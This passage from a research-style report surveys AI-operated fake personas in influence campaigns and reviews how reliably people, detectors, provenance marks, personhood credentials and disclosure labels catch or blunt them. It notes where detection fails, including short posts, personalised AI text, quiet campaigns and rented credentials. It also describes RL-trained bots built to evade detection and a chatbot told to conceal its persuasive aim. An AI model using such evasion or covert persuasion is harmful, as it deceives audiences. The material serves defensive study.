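| Russian, aimed at Armenians at home and abroad | Personas that include "Ani, 25", a probably AI-generated woman who promises honest opinions about Armenia | 10,400 |
| Iranian, aimed at the United States | Activists, students and designers who ran meme accounts | 79,400 |
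| Israeli, for paying clients in several countries | Local news sources, religious organisations and activists, with AI-written comments from automated accounts | 248,000 |

The operators of the first network made the most effort. They invented a think tank, the International Burke Institute, and an index that supposedly measured how independent each country was, and they placed research papers by fictitious authors on academic websites. Meta calls such identities "full-stack synthetic personas" because AI supplied the faces, videos, biographies and supporting documents. The operators also spent about $6,400 on Facebook and Instagram advertising and had about 200 followers on each platform, which works out to at least $16 per follower.

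A realistic persona evidently doesn't attract an audience by itself, and some of the largest audiences in the table may have cared little about who was posting. But convincing faces didn't necessarily put people off, since the networks also differed in age, number of accounts and subject. Memes probably appeal to more people than an index of sovereignty does, and Meta may have caught the think tank sooner.

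The Iranian nurse personas in Africa were the most similar to Anna, though less synthetic. Their operators overlaid activist symbols on photographs of local people and used AI mainly to make polished graphics, which suggests that they thought real faces would be more convincing or found them easier to get.

In the largest network, automated accounts posted AI-written comments under the main personas' posts to make them look popular. The operators called this arrangement "Mother-Child". To a reader, a main persona would have looked like an activist whose neighbours agreed with them. The engagement figures are nearly useless as evidence of persuasion, because some of the engagement came from the operators' own accounts.

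### What the AI developers saw

Companies that make language models see influence operations while someone is still writing the posts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine operations whose members used its Claude models. It rates them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One, for content that stays within one community on one platform, up to Category Six. Most of the content drew little or no genuine engagement.

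Anthropic traced one operation to a French advertising agency. It ran about 70 fake news websites with invented journalists, along with more than 250 X accounts that posted comments. It published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and most of the articles Anthropic identified got hardly any visible reaction. Another operation, linked to an Istanbul technology company, sold access to roughly a thousand fake accounts aimed at Malaysian voters. Both operations were rated Category Two, which here meant their content had spread across several sites or platforms without reaching real communities.

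By contrast, an operation in the Central African Republic reached Category Four because it supplied scripts to a radio station that broadcast every day. Anthropic found that state media in general had the widest genuine reach. In these cases the operators already had an audience, whereas the makers of fake journalists had to find one.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably belonged to Chinese operators. One group posed as Americans and posted comments blaming AI data centres for higher electricity bills. It had a written plan for building trustworthy personas from details of everyday life, much like Anna's dog and night shifts. OpenAI rated the activity Category One, and most of the posts it found had little or no engagement. OpenAI has a stake in the data centre debate, which would give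 it a reason to exaggerate the campaign's reach, but it reported almost none.

The same operators also posed as Chinese immigrants, mothers, students and clerks living in the United States and wrote to a YouTuber who is a former Chinese police officer, encouraging him to talk about the failures of American policy. The Iranian accounts that tagged journalists may have had a similar aim. A persona that convinces one person with a large audience doesn't need its own followers, so its follower count wouldn't reflect its influence.

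Nearly all of these figures come from companies describing operations they caught. Anthropic stopped several before they had time to build an audience, so low engagement partly reflects early discovery. Undetected personas are missing from these reports and may work better than the ones that were caught, so the figures don't show that covert personas always fail.

DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that generative AI can increase both the number and quality of foreign campaigns, but says it is still an open question whether those campaigns influence public opinion.

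### Paid actors and AI scripts

Some operators build audiences only to make money. Semafor's *Paid actors, AI writing* investigated YouTube channels whose presenters, such as "William" and "Omar", looked like ordinary people giving their views on the news. They were actors reading nearly identical scripts that appeared to be written by language models. Many of the scripts attacked Democratic politicians such as Zohran Mamdani and Gavin Newsom. Semafor calls such presenters "ghost creators".

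The Next Web's *A political video network hired real actors to read its AI scripts* reports that the actors earned $26 a video and the network reached 45 million views. AI also produced the thumbnails, headshots and websites. Semafor's *YouTube cracks down on ‘ghost creators’* (2026) reports that YouTube closed 20 channels after Semafor published its findings. The practice is older than this network. Digiday's *WTF is a ghost creator?* notes that some marketers have for years used people who make content purely from a brief.

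William counts as a synthetic persona even though his face is real. AI supplies the ideas and a human supplies the face, the reverse of the usual arrangement. The owners evidently thought a real face was worth paying $26 for, perhaps because viewers trust it more or because software that detects synthetic faces won't flag it.

One person can account for several of the 45 million views. If the average viewer watched nine videos, there were five million viewers. Many probably clicked because they already disliked Mamdani. The channels earned advertising money from each view whether or not it changed anyone's mind, so they had no financial reason to seek out people who disagreed with them, and might have earned less if they had.

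### Doctors, bullied teenagers and a sorority hopeful

Health personas sell products more directly. *Spot the Difference* (Ayala, 2026) describes a New York Times investigation that found hundreds of AI-generated wellness influencers, including "doctors", promoting supplements and making misleading health claims. Together with the fake doctors that Maldita.es counted on Facebook, this suggests that medicine is a popular field for fake experts. These findings are weaker evidence that they are effective, because someone can run hundreds of accounts cheaply even if most of them sell nothing.

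Other personas rely on sympathy rather than expertise. Semafor's *AI fuels a social media marketing scam* (2026) describes accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers that posted AI-generated videos of teenagers whose classmates bullied them for selling Christian clothes, with links to buy the clothes. A viewer who bought a shirt may have wanted to help a child or side against the bullies, so sales would reflect pity and group loyalty as well as belief in any claim.

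A persona may also attract an audience because people suspect it is fake. A writer for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) created Janie, a fictional student hoping to join a sorority at the University of Alabama, with half an hour of work a day and $100 of AI credits. The writer's account, *Your Favorite Creator Isn’t Real* (a16z, 2026), describes one Reddit thread in which people examined Janie's videos "pixel by pixel" and another in which someone guessed that a jewellery company was behind her. These comments counted as engagement, but the people who wrote them were unlikely to trust Janie's opinions.

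### From followers to changed minds

Follower, view and engagement counts leave out most of what matters for persuasion. A follower may be a bot or someone who no longer looks at the account. A view means that a video started playing, and one person may produce several. Likes and comments can come from opponents, from people who already agreed or from the operator. The operation in Malaysia offered artificial views as part of its service, and one request was for a million views on the prime minister's account.

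A rough calculation illustrates how much larger an audience can be than the number of people in it who change their minds. The first line is the Iranian network's follower count, and everything after it is an assumption chosen for illustration.

| Step | Value | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Followers, rounded from Meta's figure | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| Assumed share who are real people | 50% | 40,000 |
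| Assumed share of those who see a persuasive post and take it in | 20% | 8,000 |
| Assumed share of those whose opinion changes | 2% | 160 |

The result is 160 people in a country of more than 300 million. Because the estimate is a product, doubling any assumed share doubles the result. The most important assumption is therefore the one with the widest range of plausible values. The next table changes one share at a time.

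| Assumption | Low value | High value |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | 25%, giving 80 persuaded | 90%, giving 288 |
| Reached | 5%, giving 40 | 60%, giving 480 |
| Persuaded | 0.05%, giving 4 | 5%, giving 400 |

The share of people persuaded has by far the widest range, with its high value 100 times its low one. The low value is the lasting effect that Chen and colleagues assumed for a YouTube advertisement in their cost estimates, and the high value is the one they assumed for a chatbot conversation. Uncertainty about how many followers are real people changes the answer less than fourfold. A good measurement of how much a persona's posts persuade would therefore improve the estimate far more than better counts of fake followers.

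Two percent is probably too high for these accounts, because people who follow a page of anti-Republican memes mostly dislike Republicans already. If 80 percent of those reached already agreed with the page, persuading 2 percent of the total would mean persuading a tenth of the rest, which memes seem unlikely to do. Velez and colleagues tested eight weeks of covert argument and found an effect equivalent to about 1 percentage point. At that rate, the network would have persuaded 80 people.

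The estimate may also be too low because it counts only followers. Instagram shows posts to non-followers too, and a journalist tagged in a meme might share it. If one meme reached a million real people and persuaded only 0.05 percent of them, it would add 500 people, three times the original estimate. The result therefore depends heavily on rare successes. An operator with fifty failed accounts and one whose posts spread widely may still be satisfied, and average engagement across all fifty-one would be a poor guide to their influence.

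The 160 also includes everyone persuaded by the memes themselves. Suppose an account with no invented owner had posted the same memes to the same 8,000 people and persuaded 1.5 percent of them, or 120. The persona would then account for the remaining 40. If people followed the page without noticing its owner, the persona might account for none of the 160, unless the American identity had helped the page gain followers. None of the operators or companies described here has published a comparison of the same content posted with and without a persona.

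## How AI-operated personas are detected, and how reliably

A follower trying to tell whether a persona is real can see only its posts, pictures and profile. The platform can also see when the account was opened, how it behaves and which other accounts it resembles. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) sorts detection methods by whether they examine content, accounts or whole campaigns. Current methods work well on long texts and busy groups of accounts, but are much less reliable on a single short post or a carefully run persona.

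### What people notice

*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 that tested whether people can recognise AI-generated content. In 17 of them, with 2,285 participants, the researchers doubted that people did better than chance. In six others, with 916 participants, the researchers concluded that people did. Accuracy was clearly above 50 percent in all three studies of voices but in only 2 of 24 results on text. These counts may be slightly too pessimistic, because Ramos based the margins of error on the number of judges, each of whom often judged many items.

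In one study, 565 people tried to tell bot accounts from human ones and performed essentially at chance. In another, with only 21 participants, people who knew that their conversation partner might be an AI identified it correctly 85 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for those who, like Anna's followers, had no warning.

Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, found that 283 people with exceptional face recognition spotted synthetic faces better than 381 people with ordinary ability. Knowing the face may not help, though. Participants in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* saw the pictures at a reasonable size and could not use phones, so someone glancing at a persona's picture on a phone has a harder task.

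How well people spot AI-generated video depends on how it was made. In an experiment reported in *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim, 2026), people recognised 79 percent of clips that AI had animated from a still image, but only 43 percent of those it had generated from a written description. They also mistook 36 percent of the real footage for AI-generated video, so part of their success came from a general suspicion of the clips.

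In *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026) analysed how well people found bots over five days on a private social network. The network had 225 recruits, 86 of whom took part actively, and 80 bots trained to evade an automatic detector. Nobody reported 38 of the bots, and participants did not get better at finding bots with time. Reported accounts were more likely to be bots, especially when several people reported the same one. Bots made up 26 percent of all accounts, 47 percent of those with one report and 63 percent of those with two.

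The researchers then pooled the reports, giving more weight to those from more accurate participants. About 67 percent of the accounts flagged this way were bots, a higher share than for any existing detection program. One program flagged every account and was right 51 percent of the time, so about half the accounts in this comparison must have been bots. These percentages would be much lower on a platform where bots are rare. People and programs tended to flag different accounts, and combining them worked better than using either alone.

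### Programs that recognise AI text

Programs do far better than people on long texts. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, tested detectors on 36,427 documents, including essays, news articles, stories and reviews. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, and Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose Google model, each caught 97 percent of the texts written entirely by AI. Of 9,687 human texts in English, Pangram wrongly flagged none and Gemini one. (Finding no errors in that many texts is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.03 percent.)

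Tests on other material support the low rate of false alarms. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that an earlier version of Pangram flagged only 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period. However, that version caught only 71 percent of AI-generated texts in languages other than English.

Desai and colleagues used documents averaging 751 words, while an Instagram caption may have twenty. Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, studied text closer to that length. They had language models imitate real Reddit and Telegram users, drawing on each user's earlier messages, and trained detectors on the results. They report AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen AI message as more suspicious than a randomly chosen human one. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect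 detector would score 1.

On new messages from the same collection, the paper's best detector scored 0.97. On messages from real Twitter bots gathered in 2023, none of the paper's detectors scored above about 0.72, and the existing detectors it tested scored between 0.54 and 0.62. Averaging the scores of all of an account's messages raised one of the paper's detectors from 0.72 to 0.99, and twenty messages per account were enough to reach about 0.97. Detection could therefore be much more reliable with eight months of Anna's captions than with a single one.

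The Twitter bots were easy to detect, though. Researchers had found them because their messages revealed that they were bots, and they predate today's models. Trokhymovych and colleagues also found that text from the larger of their two models was harder to detect, so accuracy on current personas may be lower.

AI text is also harder to detect when it imitates a particular kind of person. *Evaluation of Multilingual LLMs Personalized Text Generation Capabilities* (2026) reports that three existing detectors caught about three quarters of AI texts tailored to particular groups and platforms. One reason, according to Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) in *When Personalization Tricks Detectors*, is that some features that usually distinguish AI writing from human writing give the opposite result when a model imitates an individual's style.

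Mixed authorship is harder to detect than purely AI-written text. When AI had written or polished text based on a person's ideas, the best general-purpose models recognised its contribution in roughly 80 percent of cases. Part of the shortfall depends on what counts as AI involvement, since the lightest edits in one test collection changed only about 2 percent of the words. Trying to catch mixed authorship also produces more false alarms. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two detectors on essays from before ChatGPT, and the false-alarm rate of one, GPTZero, rose about tenfold when the researchers counted its "mixed" labels and less confident verdicts as AI use.

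### Pictures

Image detectors do much worse on pictures that have circulated online than on standard test collections. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 detectors on 600 AI-generated or edited images, many of which had accompanied claims about public events, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. The ten specialised visual detectors caught 28 percent of the fakes on average and wrongly flagged 12 percent of the real photographs. The best detector, a general-purpose model called Gemini 3.8 Flash, caught 60 percent of the fakes and wrongly flagged 1.6 percent of the real photographs.

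General-purpose models can also use general knowledge. One labelled a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire as fake partly because the sign had survived. This won't help with Anna's dog, since no model has independent information about it. Surrounding text also helped. Gemini's success rate on 126 of the fakes fell from 78 to 60 percent when the original post or collage was cropped to just the picture.

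The collection contains only fakes with a documented origin, so the most convincing ones are probably missing. Detectors can also become less accurate over time. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested several on images from X and found that their accuracy declined as image generators changed. The data came from Community Notes, the system in which X's users add corrections to one another's posts. Half of the first notes on AI-generated images took nearly 12 hours or longer to appear.

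In video, a detector can also examine features such as movement and whether the lips match the sound. But a detector that checks one frame at a time would have the same weaknesses as an image detector.

### History, timing and location

Many bot detectors ignore what an account posts and look at its age, its followers and the timing and order of its activity. Automated accounts often repeat the same short sequence of actions, whereas people are more irregular, though a real creator who schedules a week of posts at once may also look automated. These detectors can seem more accurate than they are. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* points out that many benchmarks compare bots with randomly chosen users, most of whom post much less. It recommends comparing bots with genuine users who post just as often.

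In November 2025, X began showing users an "About this account" panel. According to Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, the panel shows the country or region where an account is based, how often it has changed its name and how it connects to X. People quickly found accounts that claimed to be American but were run from other countries. Fortune (2025) reports that NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, traced several popular ones to Eastern Europe, Asia or Africa. A similar panel might have exposed Emily Hart, a persona presented as living in Buffalo whose creator was in India.

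However, location is only a clue. The panel placed the American author Hank Green in Japan, and a second article in Fortune (2025) explains that travel and VPNs, which route a connection through another place, can cause such errors. X's head of product promised accuracy of "nearly 99.99%". Even at that rate, 10,000 of every 100 million accounts would have the wrong location. A foreign location also doesn't reveal a motive, and Axios' *X's new location feature exposes political accounts based outside the U.S* (2025) notes that some operators may just want money from X's revenue-sharing programme for large creators. The panel doesn't show whether AI writes the posts, either.

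### Holes in the life story

Someone who suspects Anna could look for her in a register of nurses, compare her posting times with the night shifts she claims to work, or check whether her kitchen looks the same from month to month. A false claim to a licence is strong evidence of deception, whether a person or an AI wrote it. But real nurses often leave out their surname and employer to protect themselves and their patients, so failing to find Anna proves little. Inconsistencies can also be innocent, because real people misremember dates, exaggerate and move house.

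A life story that fits together too neatly may also be suspicious. Ng and Carley (2025), in *A global comparison of social media bot and human characteristics*, found that bots tend to use words that match the identity they claim, while people often post about things that have no obvious connection with theirs. *The Impostor is Among Us* (2025) reports that stereotyped content and writing style helped people tell AI-written descriptions of imaginary people from human-written ones, though these were profiles made for product designers, not social media accounts. A real nurse may post mostly about football, but many genuine accounts stick to one subject because that is how they gained followers, so a moderator can't tell from a tidy profile alone whether its owner is invented.

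### When most flags are wrong

Even an accurate detector can flag more genuine accounts than synthetic ones if synthetic personas are rare. Suppose 1 percent of a million accounts are synthetic, and a detector catches 95 percent of them but also flags 1 percent of genuine accounts. It flags 9,500 of the 10,000 synthetic accounts and 9,900 of the 990,000 genuine ones, so only 49 percent of its flags are correct.

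The general formula uses the base rate *b*, which is the share of accounts that really are synthetic, the share of those that the detector catches, *c*, and the share of genuine accounts that it wrongly flags, *w*:

share of flags that are right = *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*w*)

The table keeps *c* at 95 percent and changes the other two.

| Share of accounts that are synthetic | 1% of genuine accounts flagged | 0.1% of genuine accounts flagged |
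|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% of flags right | 99% |
| 1% | 49% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 49% |

Catching more synthetic accounts barely increases the share of flags that are correct. If the detector caught all 10,000, that share would rise only from 49 to 50 percent, while cutting false alarms by 90 percent would raise it to 91 percent. The low false-alarm rates of the best text detectors therefore matter more than the difference between catching 95 and 97 percent.

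A platform can also use the detector to choose which accounts to examine more closely. Of all accounts, 1 in 100 is synthetic, compared with nearly 1 in 2 of those flagged, so moderators can search far more efficiently. But banning every flagged account would remove 9,900 real people.

### Twenty accounts are easier than one

Investigators can often learn more by comparing accounts than by examining them separately. In a common method described by Malkamäki and colleagues, an analyst lists what each account has done, such as posting a particular link or phrase, and then connects accounts that share an improbable number of these actions. Tightly connected clusters are possible cases of coordinated inauthentic behaviour, in which accounts work together while hiding who runs them. The method depends on genuine users acting somewhat differently from one another.

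*Agents in the Wild* (2026) applied similar ideas to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to look for agents that shared an operator. Of 27,270 agents, 13.7 percent showed at least one possible sign, such as duplicate posts, matching hours of activity or numbered versions of the same name. One of the signs was an agent replying to itself, which doesn't require a second account, so this figure isn't a count of coordinated agents.

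Once an analyst has found a linked group, even a weak test of its members can be very informative. Suppose that a test flags 60 percent of synthetic accounts and 1 percent of genuine ones. Used on single accounts in the earlier example, it would flag 6,000 synthetic and 9,900 genuine accounts, so 38 percent of its flags would be right. Now let the analyst apply it to groups of 20 linked accounts and flag a group only if at least five members test positive. If *p* is the chance that the test flags any one member, and errors are independent, the chance of flagging the group is:

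P(at least 5 of 20) = Σ C(20, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(20 − *k*), summed from *k* = 5 to 20

C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* accounts out of 20. The result is 99.97 percent for a synthetic group (*p* = 0.6) and about 1.4 in a million for a genuine group (*p* = 0.01). If the million accounts all belonged to such groups, the analyst would expect to catch practically all 500 synthetic groups and would probably not accuse any of the 49,500 genuine ones.

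The weak point is the assumption that false alarms within a group are independent. Members of a genuine group may all use the same translation program, repost the same union's statements or write in the same second language, so a trait that causes a false alarm for one member may cause false alarms for many. Suppose that 5 percent of genuine groups have such a trait, and that the test flags 20 percent of their members but nobody in the other genuine groups. The average false-alarm rate is still 1 percent, but each of the 2,475 groups with the trait now has a 37 percent chance of reaching five flags, which gives about 916 false accusations. Only 35 percent of the flagged groups would be synthetic, slightly worse than the result for single accounts.

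Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, found the same kind of uneven errors in a test on real data. They took messages from up to 195 public Telegram channels covering the conflicts in Gaza and Iran and added invented campaigns, each run by a group of 5 to 20 AI-written channels, without posting anything to Telegram. Because they had planted the campaigns, they knew which channels a detector should find.

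Detectors that looked for identical text, shared links or simultaneous posting each worked only on campaigns with that pattern. A detector that compared the meaning of messages did much better. It found every campaign in which each channel pushed its story four times a day, even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English. But when the channels posted a vague story only once a day, the ten channels it ranked most suspicious included, on average, at most one from the campaign.

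Lowering the detector's threshold enough to catch 80 percent of a quiet campaign also made it flag about 17 percent of the genuine channels in the hardest case. For a campaign of 10 channels among 195 genuine ones, that is roughly 8 correct flags and 32 false ones. The detector wrongly flagged 30 percent of the channels with an alternative view of geopolitics and 27 percent of those aligned with Iran, but only 2 percent of the Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the Israeli ones. Some of these groups were small, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Channels that relay the same news agencies or echo the same government look alike even when they are not part of a secret campaign.

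Detectors can also mistake accounts that a campaign has persuaded for part of the campaign. Antonakaki and Ioannidis built a simulation in which AI agents played the ordinary channels. Some agents repeated a campaign's story after seeing it, and the detector flagged several of them along with the campaign. All the detectors failed in this simulation, mainly because the agents already wrote so similarly. Detection on real platforms could become harder for the same reason if more genuine users let AI write their posts.

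*Generative AI and Digital Ecosystem Resilience* (2026) reports that combining several kinds of similarity, such as shared links, reposts and wording, is considerably more precise than relying on one. But these methods have nothing to compare when a persona like Anna has no related accounts and mentions the vaccine only once in eight months. An analyst can pool her posts instead, as Trokhymovych and colleagues did with whole accounts, but the detector's errors are again not independent. If it mistakes a real nurse's style for AI writing in one post, it will probably do the same in her other posts.

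### Marks attached to a picture

A platform can identify an AI picture by reading a record attached to the file. The main standard for these records, called Content Credentials, comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A camera or image generator adds signed information about the file's origin, and a platform that recognises it can display a label. This method requires no statistical guesswork, but it works only if the generator adds the record, the record survives and the platform reads it.

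In practice, one of these steps often fails. For a March 2026 audit, Indicator posted more than 200 images and videos generated with AI tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI.

| Platform | Share of the AI content that it labelled |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn and Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | about 50% |
| TikTok | about a third |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images (14%) |

All the platforms except Instagram had improved since Indicator's first audit the previous October. Results also depended on which company's tool had made the file. The IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, notes that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled everything from OpenAI's models. Instagram recognised some pictures from Meta's own generator, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not.

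The audit used well-known tools whose makers have promised to mark their output, so it probably shows labelling at its best. A picture may lack a mark because its generator doesn't add one, because it was taken with an old camera, or because a platform removed the mark. A missing mark is therefore weak evidence that a picture is real, and nurses who use ordinary phones shouldn't have to explain why their pictures have none.

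Content Credentials also describe a file's history, not the honesty of the person posting it. The IPTC explains that an addition to the standard lets creators attach a claim about who they are. A hospital could use this to sign its staff's videos. But an account for an invented nurse could still post a photograph of a real woman in uniform with an intact record from the camera.

### Proving that there is a person

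Another approach is to ask account holders to prove that they are human. *Personhood credentials* (2024) proposes that an issuer first check that a person is real and give them a credential. The person can then show a platform that their credential is valid using a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing anything else, so the platform doesn't learn their legal name. The platform can also check how many times someone has used the credential there, and so limit each person to, for example, one or three accounts.

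The method is attractive because it doesn't depend on spotting flaws in AI output, which may disappear with the next model. It also limits how many personas one operator can run. An operator who wanted a thousand personas posing as independent neighbours would need the credentials of several hundred people, even if each person were allowed three accounts. Holders could add other credentials, for example to show that they have a nursing licence without revealing who they are.

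A personhood credential protects privacy only partially. The platform may learn nothing about the user, but the issuer has to check that the applicant is a person. *Personhood Credentials* (2025) describes existing systems that scan people's irises, ask existing members to vouch for new ones or make applicants pass a test that machines are supposed to fail. Unlike a password, a stolen iris scan is hard to replace. The tests have to remain too difficult for AI as it improves, which is the problem that credentials were meant to avoid.

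A credential can't keep people anonymous if their writing identifies them. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's model, could identify the account behind 31 percent of recent Reddit comments from the text alone, and 69 percent of those by the most active users. An anonymous dissident might reasonably refuse to add an iris scan to the information that already exists about them.

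Every method will also exclude some people. Refugees may lack documents, newcomers may know nobody who can vouch for them, and others will refuse on principle. If 2 percent of the genuine users in the earlier example could not or would not enrol, a platform that required enrolment would shut out 19,800 people to stop 10,000 synthetic accounts. It could instead let them stay without a badge, but readers might then distrust them.

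Finally, people can rent out their credentials. A market for accounts already exists, as IntelEye showed when it bought 10,000 of them. If a credential cost $50 to rent and allowed one account, a network of 1,000 personas would cost $50,000, which might deter a small operator, but a single persona like Anna would cost only $50. Like the network methods, personhood credentials are much better at stopping large networks than one carefully built persona.

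### Finding AI and finding deception

Anna's operator might not need to rent a credential. Emily Hart's creator is a real person and could presumably have obtained one himself. So could the actors who read AI scripts on YouTube, and their faces would have passed any test for synthetic video. A credential shows only that a human runs the account, but the audience wants to know whether that human is the nurse they see.

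| | The speaker is who they seem to be | The speaker is invented |
|---|---|---|
| **A person writes the posts** | A nurse describes her own shift | A paid writer plays a nurse |
| **AI writes the posts** | A nurse has AI turn her notes into English | Anna |

A text detector distinguishes AI-written text from human-written text (the rows of this table), but a moderator looking for deception needs to distinguish synthetic personas from genuine accounts (the columns). The difference matters when many genuine people use AI. Suppose that 20 percent of the 990,000 genuine accounts in the earlier example post AI-written text. A detector that identified AI-written text perfectly would flag all 10,000 synthetic accounts and 198,000 genuine ones, so only about 5 percent of the flagged accounts would be synthetic personas.

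Some of the newest tests are designed to identify who had the ideas as well as who wrote the words. Desai and colleagues included stories that people had written in their own words from an AI-generated plan, which is roughly what happens when a presenter improvises from a generated script. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed the ideas to AI in 98 percent of these stories, but Gemini 4 Argon did so in only 30 percent. Even with a reliable test of this kind, a moderator would still have to find out whether the presenter believes what he is saying and has ever worked on a ward.

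## Tests of labels, disclosure and warnings, and the rules built on them

A platform that discovers that Anna is invented can delete her account, or leave it up and send her followers a message. It could tell them that AI writes her posts, or that someone is using her to discourage people from getting a vaccine. Experiments with chatbots suggest that the second message would reduce her influence much more.

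*The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) proposes a theory that predicts this. Persuasion knowledge is what people know about persuaders' goals and tactics, and about how to cope with them. For example, a customer who learns that a shop assistant works on commission will reconsider the assistant's compliments about a coat. The model calls this a "change of meaning". *Disclosing Influencer Marketing on YouTube to Children* (Boerman and van Reijmersdal, 2020) applies the term to viewers who realise that a video made for fun was also an advertisement.

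An AI label won't necessarily have this effect, because people use AI for recipes and translations as well as propaganda, and readers can know that a machine wrote a text without knowing what anyone wants from them. Even a reader who recognises a persuasion attempt may decide that it is fair and agree with it.

### AI labels on written arguments

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants read that an expert AI model had written the message, others read that a human policy expert had, and the rest read nothing about the author.

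Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. Messages with the AI label were 1.04 points less persuasive than those with the human label (95 percent confidence interval, 2.89 less to 0.80 more). They were 0.11 points more persuasive than those with no label (1.73 less to 1.96 more). Neither difference was statistically significant, and the labels didn't detectably change how accurate people thought the messages were or whether they would share them.

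Most participants believed the labels. About 95 percent of those who saw the AI label thought that AI had written the message, compared with 31 percent of those who saw no label, so the label changed what roughly 64 percent of readers believed about the author. If it affected persuasion only through that belief, its effect on those readers was about 0.2 points (0.11 / 0.64), with a range from −2.7 to 3.1. A penalty of more than about 3 of the 10 points is unlikely.

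Older participants were an exception, with a penalty of about 3 points for the AI label compared with the human one. Both labels included the word "expert", and Gallegos and colleagues chose policies on which few people had firm views. The messages relied on evidence, which may persuade people regardless of who presents it. Evidence had this effect in the conversations that Boissin and colleagues attributed to a human expert or an AI.

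Other researchers have found that people dislike AI authorship. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes 13 experiments, with more than 3,000 participants in total, in which disclosing the use of AI reduced trust. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes another experiment in which participants judged arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI. But a message that people rate poorly can still change their minds, so measuring their opinions before and after they read it is the better test of persuasion.

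### Labels on pictures and videos

AI labels seem to matter more for pictures. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with misleading AI-generated images. In their first experiment, an "AI-generated" label reduced belief in a post's claim by 0.14 SD. In the second, a label that also warned the image could mislead people reduced it by 0.34 SD. Labels that mentioned only AI had no clear effect on whether people said they would like or share the post.

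A picture of an explosion is evidence only if it shows a real explosion, just as Anna's remark about her ward is evidence only if she works on one. A label that made her followers doubt that she works on a ward could therefore reduce her influence more than the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues suggests.

A warning would probably leave some of a deepfake's influence intact. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, made a deepfake in which a fictional official admitted taking a bribe. They asked viewers how sure they were of his guilt, on a scale from −3 to 3. In one experiment, the average was 2.14 without a warning and 0.62 among people who had first read that this particular video was a deepfake. It was −0.29 among people who saw a version with the confession obscured by noise. Compared with that baseline,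 the warning removed about 63 percent of the video's influence.

Many people who believed the warning still relied on the video. This may be partly because the official was fictional, so participants could reasonably assume that the researchers had written a story about a guilty man. Another experiment used a video of a fictional vegan influencer confessing to eating meat. People who saw the fake version with a warning were less sure that she had done it than people who saw a real recording without one, but their average was still 1.04.

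In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) used an AI-generated witness who said she had seen a politician drive away from a crash. Participants who were warned thought the politician less likely to be guilty than unwarned participants did, but more likely than people who never saw the witness. Participants saw her for less than a minute, so the experiment is weak evidence of how warnings would affect trust in a persona people have followed for months.

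### Telling people what the chatbot is for

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared an AI label with a disclosure of purpose. In late July 2026, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot about one of 60 policies, chosen because earlier AI conversations about them had been persuasive. The researchers introduced the conversation as outreach from a campaign and instructed the chatbot to persuade people with facts and evidence while hiding that goal.

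Everyone talked to the same chatbot. One group saw no disclosure. A second saw a card with an "AI-generated" label before the conversation and a banner throughout it. A third saw the same label on a card that also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its purpose.

| Disclosure | Average shift towards the chatbot's position |
|---|---|
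| None | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label, purpose and instructions | 6.3 points |

After adjustment for earlier attitudes and topic, the AI label changed persuasion by 0.06 points (90 percent confidence interval −1.97 to 2.08). Adding the purpose and instructions reduced persuasion by 6.8 points (95 percent confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3). The estimated reduction appeared on all 60 issues and didn't detectably depend on whether people had supported the policy beforehand.

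People who saw the instructions reported being more aware that someone had tried to persuade them, found the conversation more manipulative and argued back more in their heads. They weren't noticeably angrier. They also stayed slightly longer than the group without a disclosure, so leaving early doesn't explain the smaller effect. These results fit the persuasion knowledge model, but most of the measurements came after people had given their final opinions, so they can't establish what caused the change.

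The AI label gave participants almost no new information, since between 98 and 99 percent of every group, including the one without a label, said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot. In the unlabelled group, 29.5 percent wrongly remembered seeing a label. The experiment shows that a label has little effect on people who already know they are talking to a machine, but it doesn't test what happens when people learn that a nurse they believed to be human is AI.

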